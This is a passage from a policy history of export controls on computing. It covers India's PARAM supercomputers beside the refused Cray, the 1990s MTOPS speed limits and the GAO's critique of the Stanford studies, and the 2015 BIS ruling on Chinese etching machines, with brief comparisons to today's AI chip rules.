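The processors in the PARAM 8000 were transputers from Inmos, a British chipmaker. Transputers have built-in communication links, so engineers can wire many of them together. C-DAC designed the rest of the machine and wrote more than a million lines of software for the series. Patnaik's statement that "only the chips were imported" is accurate but understates India's dependence on foreign suppliers, since the chips did all the computing. Stanford researchers later surveyed the other Indian groups that built parallel machines in these years, and those groups also bought their processors abroad.

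| Machine | Builder | Start of project | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flosolver | National Aerospace Laboratories | 1986 | Intel |
| PARAM | C-DAC | August 1988 | Inmos, then Intel and Sun |
| PACE | ANURAG, a defense laboratory | August 1988 | Motorola, then SPARC |
| ANUPAM | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre | About 1992 | Intel |

All these suppliers except Inmos were American or sold American-designed chips. When C-DAC found the transputers too slow in 1992, it made Intel's i860 the main processor of its next model, the PARAM 8600. By then the American government was holding up the sale of a complete Cray to India while Indian laboratories built parallel computers around American chips.

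Assembling a machine from imported parts is a weaker kind of availability than making the whole machine at home, because it lasts only as long as someone sells the parts. The PARAM 8000, with its British chips, would have had a better case than the PARAM 8600 on the origin criterion, which a European turbine with a GE rotor would have failed. In practice, however, the parts were harder to control than complete supercomputers, because chipmakers sold these processors in large numbers for workstations and other equipment, while Cray sold a few expensive machines to customers it knew.

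The defense laboratory, ANURAG, also tried to design its own chip. Venkataraman (1996), in *Parallel Computers*, a memoir by ANURAG's founder, describes a coprocessor, a chip that helps the main processor with arithmetic. It ran three times as fast as the Motorola part it was meant to replace. No factory in India could make it, so ANURAG had it manufactured abroad. Because of delays there and difficulties in arranging volume production, faster processors had overtaken the chip by the time it arrived. Venkataraman concluded that a country needs manufacturing as well as design. C-DAC also depended on foreign factories for years. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* describes a later PARAM with IBM processors and a C-DAC communications chip made in a foreign factory. Huawei's use of foreign dies and memory raises the same question for AI chips, which is whether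 domestic design is enough without domestic manufacturing.

### PARAM beside the refused Cray

Supporters of the Indian program often compared the machines by peak speed, the rate a computer would reach if every processor worked without pause. The best-known comparison comes from a Washington Post article, Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery*. It reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than a Cray India had agreed to buy. Later retellings attach the figure to the PARAM 8000, but the latest model in 1993 was the PARAM 8600. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) gives the 8600 a peak of 6,000 MFLOPS. Dividing by 28 gives about 214 MFLOPS for the Cray, roughly the peak of one X-MP processor.

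On that basis, the two-processor X-MP/24 that Washington refused would have peaked at about 430 MFLOPS. The PARAM 8000, at about 1,000, had a little over twice its peak speed, not 28 times.

The PARAM's advantage shrinks or disappears on real work. Patnaik reports that the 256-processor PARAM 8000 sustained between 100 and 200 MFLOPS in applications, 10 to 20 percent of its peak, because the processors spent time waiting for one another. The X-MP/24 would have matched that by running at between a quarter and a half of its own peak. A Cray could exceed that share of its peak on programs that repeat the same operation over long lists of numbers, as weather models do, and fall below it on others. The two machines therefore had comparable sustained speeds, and which was faster depended on the program.

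They differed more clearly in software. Scientists used the PARAM 8000 through a personal computer, a Sun workstation or a MicroVAX, and had to divide their programs among its processors by hand. C-DAC trained more than 200 people to do this. Venkataraman, who admired parallel machines, noted that they help only with problems that can be split up, and that American scientists with access to a Cray were slow to adopt them.

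The weather center provided the most direct test. After a meeting in November 1992, the Indian government invited the builders of home-made parallel computers to run the center's forecasting programs, according to *Usability of parallel processing computers in numerical weather prediction* (Sinha and Nanjundiah, 1998). Participants disagreed about the outcome. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version, told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. Bhatkar answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both had an interest in the answer, since Bhasin had by then joined Silicon Graphics, Cray's new owner, and Bhatkar ran C-DAC.

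According to Dhekne, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre later supplied an ANUPAM system for operational forecasts, so an Indian machine eventually did the job for which India had wanted a Cray. The weather center, NCMRWF, nevertheless bought new Crays in 2001 and 2006, by its own account.

C-DAC sold few machines. Auerbach counted 14 PARAM buyers by March 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. By 1996 the total was about 30, four of them abroad. Auerbach gave the price as $350,000, probably for a machine with far fewer than 256 processors. If all 30 sold at that price, C-DAC took in $10.5 million over five years, about the price of one basic Cray.

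### Whether the refusal created the rival

Cray complained after losing a second Indian order. In 1990 it had built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Bush administration officials then argued for two years over safeguards. According to Halan, the Indian government balked at a proposal to station Cray representatives at the institute. India withdrew in December 1992, and Cray used the machine to test spare parts at its Wisconsin factory. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, told Auerbach that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own computer makers. She asked why an Indian buyer would now want a Cray when it could get a cheaper machine without needing hard currency.

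The dispute over the Bangalore machine cannot have prompted India to build PARAM, because C-DAC started work on it in 1988 and delivered the first one in 1991. Only the earlier dispute over the weather computer came early enough to do so. Patnaik dates India's decision to build a supercomputer to 1987 and gives two motives: the delays in getting the Cray, and a firm belief that Indian scientists could develop the technology themselves. By the time C-DAC opened, the United States had agreed to sell India the X-MP/14. India bought the Cray and also paid for a home-built machine, so C-DAC was more than a substitute for an import it could not get.

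Some of the work also began without any refusal. The National Aerospace Laboratories had its first Flosolver running in 1986, while the Cray talks were still under way. Patnaik attributes it to the laboratory's need for more computing power and to similar work abroad. The Indian government had already set up a mission to develop Indian telephone switches, and in February 1988 it asked the same organization to build a parallel computer. Cheap microprocessors, which made all these projects possible, would have reached India whatever the United States decided about Crays.

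Cray's argument is stronger for the weapons laboratories, where refusal was plainly a cause of two home-built machines. In March 1987, the month of Reagan's letter, the defense minister's scientific adviser, V. S. Arunachalam, told Venkataraman that India's combat aircraft program needed a supercomputer and that "the CRAY is not available to us". He proposed a parallel machine as the only alternative, which led to PACE. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre built ANUPAM after judging its computing program too vulnerable.

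The refusal may have pushed India to build its own hardware, but it was also an obstacle. PACE-128, which ANURAG finished in 1992, ran large problems at a little over 30 MFLOPS, about a seventh of the peak of one X-MP processor. The aircraft designers did not get a machine approaching 1,000 MFLOPS until some years later. If the control was meant to keep fast computers away from Indian military projects, it delayed them by at least five years. Venkataraman blamed the American embargo of the late 1970s and 1980s for prolonging a computer "drought" that left Indian scientists out of the habit of writing large programs. In 1996 he thought they had still not recovered.

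Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group opposed to such sales, welcomed PARAM as proof that the policy worked. He told Auerbach that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. His point is about comparable quality. It holds for PACE in 1992 and for PARAM's software, but less well for PARAM's speed, which was close to that of the Cray in question.

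When the United States relaxed its controls in the mid-1990s, Indian engineers argued that imports would hurt India's own supercomputer industry. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, told Martin and Raghuram that laboratories with new Crays would neglect their own machines, and that Washington would then refuse them the latest models again. Bhatkar thought the Americans now wanted to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing, and asked why India should let them compete. The worry had some basis, since C-DAC had lost several key engineers to Silicon Graphics and even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre was planning to buy a Cray. This supports the claim that imports weaken demand for domestic substitutes, but it also shows that Indian users preferred American machines when they could get them. The Indian Institute of Science, whose X-MP never arrived, had installed an IBM supercomputer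 by 1994, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*.

C-DAC survived the competition, but with a small share of its home market. In Kuvelkar's 2019 list of India's fastest computers, the top three were Crays, including one at the Indian Institute of Science. C-DAC's fastest PARAM ranked seventh and used Intel processors.

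## The computer speed limits of the 1990s: the Stanford studies and the GAO's objection

India's home-built machines showed that engineers could make a fast computer from chips sold on the open market. Through the 1990s, American officials still tried to keep the fastest computers from weapons designers in Russia and China by setting a speed limit. Exporters needed a license to sell a computer above the limit and could sell slower ones with far fewer conditions. Chip performance was doubling about every 18 months, so any limit soon went out of date. Computer makers, the Clinton administration and Congress argued over how fast the limit should rise.

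### A limit shared with Japan

By the early 1980s Japanese companies were competing with American ones to make the world's fastest computers. In 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports together, so that neither country's makers could take orders that the other's had to refuse. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes the arrangement as informal at first. For seven years the governments worked from a list of about ten machines. The Commerce Department published no rules and settled the conditions of each sale with the few American makers, who came to suspect that the Japanese government was more lenient with their rivals. Conditions could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that logged the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it.

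In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a number, 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). COCOM had adopted the MTOPS measure a year earlier. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from how fast its processors carried out instructions and the length of the numbers they handled, with a formula for combining several processors. They could rate any machine from its specifications without running a program on it. Like TPP in today's chip rules, MTOPS measured theoretical speed, not performance on real problems.

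Each government had 30 days to review the other's license applications. The limit soon looked too low, because by early 1993 Silicon Graphics was selling workstations that exceeded 195 MTOPS. One of its employees challenged President Clinton about the rule when he visited the company. Clinton's officials asked Japan to accept 2,000 MTOPS and settled for 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. A year later the administration began another review and commissioned the Stanford study for it.

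### Two bounds

Goodman, an information systems professor, and his co-authors began with three conditions that export controls on computers have to meet. An important military problem must require a fast computer, an adversary must have the scientists and weapons programs to use one, and the computers must have features that let governments keep track of them. Goodman and his co-authors thought all three conditions had held during the Cold War, and they wanted a test that officials could repeat every year to see whether the conditions still held. The test produces a lower and an upper bound, and officials choose a speed limit between them.

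The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer an adversary can get regardless of what Washington does, because a limit below that speed would be pointless. That computer might be one the adversary's own engineers built or a Western machine that governments cannot track.

Goodman and colleagues decided which Western machines belonged in that category by their controllability, an idea the National Academies' computer subpanel had emphasized in 1991. They considered a machine's size, the age of the models in circulation, the number of units sold, the use of dealers, the price of the cheapest version, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. A large Cray was easy to track because it needed its own cooling and power supply, and the maker's engineers installed and serviced it.

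The Challenge line from Silicon Graphics was much harder to track. Customers had installed several thousand, many of them bought through dealers. In 1994 a similar Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could order a small version under the limit and later make it much faster by adding processor boards. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when owners began selling their machines second-hand.

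The upper bound is the speed needed by the least demanding military application above the lower bound. Any higher limit would allow the export of computers that can run that application. The speed an application needs is that of the slowest computer on which the work is still useful. An aircraft designer can wait overnight for a result, but a ship defending itself against a missile cannot. The minimum for a given problem tends to fall over time as programmers find better methods, while the lower bound rises, so most applications eventually can no longer be controlled.

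Estimating those minimums was the weakest part of the work. The Defense Department had data on about 700 applications, but most of it recorded the computers that scientists were using or hoped to buy. Finding out the minimum they needed required interviews, and Goodman and colleagues had only three months for the whole study. They still concluded that the computing power needed to design a basic nuclear weapon or do significant code-breaking, the two traditional reasons for controlling supercomputers, was already beyond control. A network of ordinary workstations could supply enough power for the code-breaking.

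### Computers built in Russia, China and India

Soviet engineers had tried since the 1960s to make up for slow chips by combining many of them. The fastest computer they put into series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, peaked at 94 MFLOPS. In the early 1990s the institute that developed it built four units of a faster design, then stopped because nobody could pay for more. By 1995 Boris Babayan, the head of the Elbrus program, was working in Moscow under contract to Sun Microsystems, an American company.

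Chinese engineers at the National Defense Science and Technology University in Changsha began work in 1978 on a computer modeled on the Cray-1. Their Galaxy-1 passed its state tests in 1983. The Galaxy-2 followed in 1992 with four processors and a speed of 400 MFLOPS, close to the peak speed of the two-processor Cray that Washington had refused India five years earlier. The university was developing a third model in 1995. At least a dozen other Chinese institutes were building parallel computers, many of them with Western chips, which had usually been on the market for some time. The Chinese government paid for this work piecemeal because it was concentrating its money on products that could compete abroad.

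India's PARAM convinced Goodman and colleagues that a country could build advanced computers without a strong chip industry. But they found that American workstation makers had overtaken all three countries. These companies had begun putting many processors into one machine, and the performance of their multiprocessor models had risen a hundredfold in three years. Goodman and colleagues put the fastest uncontrollable Western machine of 1995 at about 4,200 MTOPS. MTOPS and MFLOPS are roughly equivalent, so that machine was about ten times as fast as the Galaxy-2.

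Goodman and colleagues expected Russian, Chinese and Indian engineers to keep improving their machines but to stay months or years behind. Everyone used the same commercial chips, most of them American designs, but American computer makers got technical details and supplies from the chipmakers sooner and spent far more on software.

The lower bound in 1995 therefore came from American computers, whereas foreign availability requires a source outside the United States. If a Chinese laboratory could buy a second-hand Silicon Graphics machine through a dealer in a third country, the control was failing by the Stanford test, but an exporter could not have used that sale to claim foreign availability.

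### Choosing a limit for 1996

By the estimates of Goodman and colleagues, an official choosing a limit in late 1995 to last through 1996 had a range of 4,800 to 7,000 MTOPS. They put the lower bound at 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, when the machines launched in 1995 would turn two years old. The top of the range came from the nearest group of important military applications, which needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS and included acoustic sensor development, radar image processing, and shipboard infrared systems for finding and tracking targets. Another group, at 10,000 to 15,000, included military weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft and simulations of nuclear blasts.

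A limit of 5,000 would control almost everything that governments could control, but it would be obsolete within a year or so. A limit of 7,000 would last through 1996 and would release very few applications that a limit of 4,000 had not already released. Exporters would gain little at first, since makers had sold only several tens of computers at that level worldwide, at multimillion-dollar prices. But within one to three years, such machines would cost less than a million dollars and sell in much larger numbers. A limit of 10,000 would release the sensor and radar applications sooner than necessary.

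By 1997 the lower bound would have passed 7,000. The official would then have to give up most of the first group of applications and choose again, this time between 7,600 and 10,000. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least once a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a machine stays controllable for two years. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that this might be too optimistic, because workstation makers often sold 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime total in that period. If a machine became uncontrollable after one year, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would start to become obsolete during 1996.

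### The four tiers of 1996

In October 1995, Clinton announced new computer export rules that sorted countries into four tiers. The rules took effect the following January. GAO called the Stanford study a key element in the decision.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
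| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan and others | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programs |
| 4 | Countries that Washington linked to terrorism | The government banned almost all sales |

The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3 was the top of the Stanford range for 1996. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was less than half the bottom of that range, so by the Stanford reasoning it covered machines that could no longer be controlled. Officials told GAO that they had chosen the military limit in interagency meetings to be conservative, but they had no minutes of those meetings. The lower limit could still be useful as a warning system because it forced exporters to ask who was buying.

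Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is difficult in China without information that sometimes only the government has. The Commerce Department approved 395 export licenses for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses.

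Some sales broke even the relaxed rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers illegally, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export laws and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Congress had already tightened the system in the defense authorization act for 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The government had ten days to object and had to inspect each machine after delivery.

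### The GAO's review and the administration's reply

Senator Thad Cochran, who led the subcommittee that oversaw the issue, asked GAO to examine the basis for the 1996 rules. GAO reported in September 1998 that the Stanford study had two significant limitations. It gave no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and it did not assess how countries of concern could use them, although that was part of its assignment.

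The criticism of the evidence was largely fair. Goodman and colleagues had reported company estimates that a model becomes hard to track between 200 units and several thousand, a range too wide to settle a close case. They also defined controllability partly by the cost that government and industry would tolerate, but never estimated that cost. At a hearing on the day the report came out, Cochran asked whether a computer could then be "uncontrollable" simply because nobody was willing to pay to control it. Harold Johnson of GAO answered that one could read the definition that way, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). GAO had also asked government agencies whether countries of concern had upgraded American machines in violation of the rules, and the agencies produced no evidence of this.

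Goodman told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data on foreign uses, and the administration relaxed the controls without it. The Department of Energy finished a study of nuclear uses only in June 1998, two and a half years after the new rules took effect. It concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear program most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan, after their tests in May 1998, could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. These findings show that such exports could do harm, but not that a license rule could have prevented it, since machines of that speed were below the Stanford lower bound.

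GAO also checked foreign availability, using the description in the Export Administration Act of 1979. It found only five foreign companies that competed with American makers:

- Three were Japanese. Two of them said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third reported its sales only by region.
- One was German and had sold several computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries.
- One was British and had never sold a system outside the European Union.

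Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. Russia, China and India made their own machines, but GAO believed their capabilities were limited, and its sources put Russia between three and ten years behind. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, conceded at the hearing that GAO was probably right by the legal standard, but argued that the standard was wrong for computers. American companies dominated the market, but they sold thousands of machines in countries that did not control what buyers later did with them. Washington could keep those machines from China only by restricting sales to everyone, including its closest allies.

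He also objected that the legal test required comparable quality and sufficient quantity, as if China needed an industry that could compete with IBM. He said the Chinese needed "four or five, or maybe ten" computers for weapons work. But Part 768 defines sufficient quantity as the amount that meets a controlled country's military needs, so ten machines might have been enough. His objection applies better to GAO's survey of export sales than to the rule. To meet the rule's test, he would have had to show that Chinese engineers could build ten comparable machines, and he referred the senators to the intelligence agencies for that.

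Reinsch had better evidence on controllability than the Stanford study offered. By his count, makers had sold a few thousand computers rated between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS and some hundreds of faster ones. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel with substantial numbers of computers for sale, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. This is good evidence against the 2,000 limit for military buyers but weaker support for the 7,000 limit, because he did not say how many of the machines for sale were near that speed.

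Reinsch also argued that exports brought in about half of American computer companies' revenue, which paid for research that the Pentagon relied on. He predicted that if the United States left a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European companies would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months, but he offered no evidence for that timing. Exporters told GAO that the new notification rule had not changed their sales.

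By then Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer had applied the same method to newer data in a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found that controls were still viable but much weaker. Many military applications needed fast computers, but few met all three conditions: great importance to national security, a country of concern likely to pursue the application, and a need for computing power that governments could still deny.

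When the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, released the second study, it announced that the first study's predictions had proved correct, describing them as a forecast that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. Goodman and colleagues had in fact forecast that computers of about 7,500 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by then, a much stronger prediction than the one the bureau said had come true.

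### Clusters of ordinary computers

Because owners could upgrade some machines, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer proposed that the government rate each computer at the highest speed it could reach rather than its speed when it left the factory. GAO suggested that officials study this idea, along with physical changes to the machines that would stop buyers in tier 3 countries from adding processors.

Neither remedy could deal with clusters. A cluster is a group of computers that work on the same problem over a network. Each computer can be slow enough to export freely, so the government has no single fast machine to license or inspect. In 1995 engineers could connect workstations with commercial networking equipment and coordinate them with free software from the internet. They did not always need to buy the computers, since many offices left theirs idle at night and on weekends. Goodman and colleagues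 pointed out that there was no approved way to calculate a cluster's MTOPS.

Goodman and colleagues nevertheless refused to let clusters set the lower bound, because the networks connecting a cluster's processors were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated computer, in both the amount of data they carried and the delay. Poor connections matter little when a problem splits into independent pieces, such as trying many code keys, but they matter a great deal in weather forecasting, where each processor calculates one patch of the atmosphere and constantly needs results from its neighbors. They cited a test in which a cluster of workstations ran a weather model four times slower than a single Cray processor and gained little from having more than eight machines. The researchers calculated that even with a network 100 times faster, the cluster would reach only half the Cray's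 speed.

About two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programs that Goodman and colleagues examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of computers whose export could not be controlled. Clusters were much less useful on aircraft and ships, where space and electrical power are limited and vibration can break connections. A control on fast, compact computers could therefore still hamper an adversary's radar planes after it no longer hampered the adversary's weapons designers. It could also make the designers' work slower and more expensive, since a laboratory with a cluster has to divide up its programs and manage many machines. Goodman and colleagues counted the delay and expense as a success for the policy.

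Faster chips made clusters more attractive every year. At the 1998 hearing, Reinsch held up a new IBM processor, smaller than a fingernail, that would run at more than 2,000 MTOPS. At 2,000 MTOPS each, 14 of them would total 28,000 and 35 would total 70,000, though a cluster would deliver less than that on most real problems.

The government kept raising the limit. According to GAO, it had revised the controls four times since 1993, most recently in February 2000. It still fell short on the analysis GAO had asked for. GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, a November 1999 audit, found that the President's report to Congress on that summer's increase met only two of the law's three requirements.

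Later in 2000 the limit for countries of concern stood at 28,000 MTOPS, four times the civilian limit of 1996. GAO then called the system ineffective because people had already built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. In 1998 it had faulted the administration for relaxing the limit without evidence, but now it doubted that a limit on individual machines could work at all. Both positions can be right, because countries of concern might be unable to buy a comparable foreign supercomputer but still able to buy the parts for a cluster. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reflects the change by counting a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

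President Clinton raised the limit again to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, and President Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers and gives more weight to the specialized vector processors in traditional supercomputers than to ordinary ones. The new measure better reflected performance in scientific computing, but it still rated individual machines. Reinsch had told the senators in 1998 that "the secret here is the chips, it's not the box," and the AI chip rules now set limits for individual chips. Those rules also face a version of the cluster problem, because Huawei links many weaker chips to compete with systems built from fewer, faster ones.

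## Chinese etching machines, 2014 to 2015: a claim upheld after a factory visit

The computer disputes of the late 1990s never went through the formal foreign availability procedure. BIS opened no assessments for more than 20 years, until July 2014, when SEMI (Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International), a trade association for makers of chipmaking equipment, filed a claim about etching machines. SEMI said that a Chinese company already made machines as good as the ones American firms needed a license to sell in China. BIS agreed within seven months, after its staff visited a Chinese toolmaker and a chip factory. In 2023 it reimposed controls on some etching machines.

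### What an etching machine does

A chip factory builds a circuit in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the material underneath. Liquid chemicals can do the cutting, but they usually eat sideways as fast as they eat downward, which ruins very narrow lines. A plasma etcher is called "dry" because it uses an electrically charged gas instead of a liquid. An electric field drives the charged particles straight down into the wafer, so the cut is anisotropic (much faster in one direction than in the others) and leaves the nearly vertical walls that engineers need to pack transistors closely together.

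The control covered machines designed or optimized for critical dimensions of 65 nanometers or less, meaning the width of the smallest feature the machine has to produce accurately. It applied only if the machine also kept its results uniform to within 10 percent across the wafer, excluding the outer 2 millimeters. A machine that etches well only in the middle of the wafer wastes the chips around it.

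The United States controlled these machines under its Wassenaar commitments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) describes their use in making flash memory, microwave circuits and other devices for radars, satellite communications and mobile phone networks. SEMI answered, in Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review*, that the vast majority of commercial etching technology is used to make chips for ordinary computers, communications and consumer electronics.

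### The claim and the visits

SEMI's Jonathan Davis complained that following the license rules took time and money, and that foreign customers might hold the delays against American suppliers. He did not complain that BIS was refusing licenses, so the control may already have been keeping little equipment from Chinese factories.

SEMI's best source of evidence was Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai toolmaker that competed with SEMI's American members. AMEC's cooperation "helped validate the foreign availability assertion", according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI Wins Semiconductor Etch Equipment Export Control Ruling*. In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment had worried that gathering evidence from foreign firms could amount to industrial espionage, but AMEC volunteered its evidence. It did so even though a successful claim would expose it to freer American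 competition at home, probably because it valued an official American finding that a Chinese etcher matched the American ones.

The Commerce Department had already admitted AMEC to a program that lets approved Chinese firms receive certain controlled American goods without a license for each shipment, as Semiconductor Today's *China’s AMEC granted Validated End-User status by US Department of Commerce* (August 2013) reported.

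The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its assessment on September 8, 2014 and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names of Chinese models and their makers, production quantities, sales and exports, tests of any Chinese machines that American companies had imported, and estimates of what the control cost American firms. Officials then met with other agencies, took evidence from exporters and traveled to China. The bureau's *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) describes two visits there, one to a producer whose equipment met the control specification and one to a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) that was using a Chinese etching tool.

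The foundry visit was the more valuable. A toolmaker can show visitors an impressive prototype that nobody has bought, but a foundry has to sell working chips, so it has little reason to put a bad machine on its production line. Still, the foundry stood to gain easier access to American equipment if the claim succeeded, and BIS mentioned only one Chinese tool there. Factories use many etchers for different layers, so one Chinese machine would not show that the foundry could manage without American ones.

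Site visits also depend on the host's consent. AMEC and the foundry both had something to gain from allowing a visit, but a Chinese AI chipmaker under American sanctions might refuse.

Eric Hirschhorn, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, signed a positive determination on February 4, 2015, and BIS published it five days later. The assessment took five months, compared with an average of 16 months for the cases the Commerce Department finished in the 1980s.

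### What BIS published and what it left out

Hirschhorn found that the machines met all four criteria, but the published ruling is brief and contains much better evidence for some criteria than for others.

The evidence that the machines were available in fact was strong, because officials had seen both a maker and a user in China. The origin criterion was also easy to meet, since Part 768 requires only that the maker be outside American jurisdiction. BIS did not say how many American parts the Chinese machines contained. AMEC's place in the end-user program suggests that it wanted controlled American goods for its own work. That made no legal difference in 2015, but it affected how long China could keep making the machines if Washington cut off the parts.

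BIS asked for production figures but published none. This gap was less serious because the law defined sufficient quantity by military need. China's armed forces need chips rather than etching machines, and one factory can make a great many chips. A modest number of Chinese etchers could therefore meet the military standard while commercial chipmakers kept buying most of their equipment abroad. Even in 2025, Chinese tools of all kinds made up only about 35 percent of the equipment installed in China's chip factories, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*.

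On quality, BIS reported that the producer's equipment met the control specification, but it published nothing about maintainability or service life, which the legal test also covers. It gave no figures for yields or wafers processed per hour, and no comparison with the machines of Applied Materials and Lam Research, the leading American suppliers. It did not say which kinds of etcher its staff had seen. In 2013 AMEC sold machines for cutting insulating layers and for drilling the vertical connections between stacked chips. Etching silicon and metal layers requires other machines, which the control also covered.

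BIS had promised to protect companies' confidential information, which may explain why it named no firms. It could still have published a national total or a range of yields without revealing any one company's data, but it did not, so outsiders had to trust the agency's judgment.

### From a license exception to decontrol

The Wassenaar members had agreed to the control, so BIS sent the State Department a proposal to have it removed from their common list. In the meantime, a May rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) made the machines eligible for License Exception CIV, a step SEMI had said it would seek. The exception let exporters sell to most civilian buyers in countries of national security concern without a license. It also covered software and technology for developing and producing the machines, although SEMI's claim and the two visits had concerned only the machines.

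The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2015 to delete the control. The United States made the change in September 2016 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). That rule also removed the exception for etching machines, since the control it applied to no longer existed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abolished License Exception CIV for all other goods in June 2020. It explained in *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) that civilian and military technology were merging in the countries concerned, and that supposedly civilian buyers had diverted American goods to military users. The decision did not bring back the etching control, but it undermined the interim arrangement's assumption that an exporter could tell a civilian chip factory from a military supplier.

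### Etching machines under control again

BIS restricted American etchers again in October 2022, when it began to require licenses for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The rule depended on what the factory produced, so an exporter could still sell the same machine to a factory making older chips. BIS also restricted supplies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools, which put pressure on firms like AMEC.

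A year later BIS returned etching machines to the control list itself, using the paragraph number it had emptied in 2016. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* describes a much narrower group of machines than the old control did. Some etch sideways, removing silicon-germanium while leaving the silicon beside it almost untouched. Chipmakers need this for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around the channel that carries it. Other machines in the group cut downward with refinements such as pulsed plasma, or remove material roughly one layer of atoms at a time.

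BIS explained in two sentences how this was consistent with the 2015 ruling. It recalled that the earlier control had ended because the machines were available from countries outside Wassenaar, and stated that the new group was "only available from Wassenaar Arrangement Participating States". The two decisions are consistent, because a Chinese machine that met the 65-nanometer specification in 2014 doesn't show that China could make one for gate-all-around transistors. But the statement about the new group is also a finding about foreign availability, and BIS cited no named suppliers, tests or visits to support it.

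Several companies had told BIS that some of the equipment it restricted in 2022 was available from foreign makers. BIS replied that its revised list generally addressed such concerns, and invited comments on any changes in foreign availability since October 2022. Another commenter wrote that the basic chipmaking equipment on the list was already widely available in China. BIS answered only that it prioritized coordinating controls with allied governments.

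BIS was firmer about Chinese toolmakers. When one commenter asked it to exempt the production of tools for older chips, BIS replied that restricting China's ability to build its own equipment was critical to keeping China from making advanced chips. BIS had lifted a control in 2015 because of Chinese toolmaking, but by 2023 it treated that toolmaking as a reason to extend controls to the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy from abroad. The origin criterion had allowed BIS to disregard this dependence on foreign parts in 2015.

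The new etching controls were imposed for both national security and regional stability reasons, so another successful claim by SEMI under Part 768 would not be enough to lift the controls on the machines.

### Whether the ruling was right

The ruling was probably right under the test in Part 768. AMEC's later sales make it unlikely that its machines were built only for show. Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that AMEC had delivered more than 6,800 etching and deposition machines to over 150 production lines by June 2025. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has bought at least 800 pieces of AMEC equipment, according to a report cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Export Curbs Backfire?* (2026). These figures are weaker evidence about 2014, when the company was much smaller. China's state chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*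 notes, and public money helped Chinese toolmakers survive the years when American etchers were easier to buy.

The control itself was weak because its limit of "65 nanometers or less" had no lower end. It covered both machines that could just manage 65 nanometers and the American machines that leading chipmakers were using in 2015 for 14-nanometer chips. A Chinese toolmaker only had to match the specification for the claim to succeed, and that removed the control from every machine in the category, including the best. A foreign product can therefore meet a control threshold while the target country still cannot get the most capable tools.

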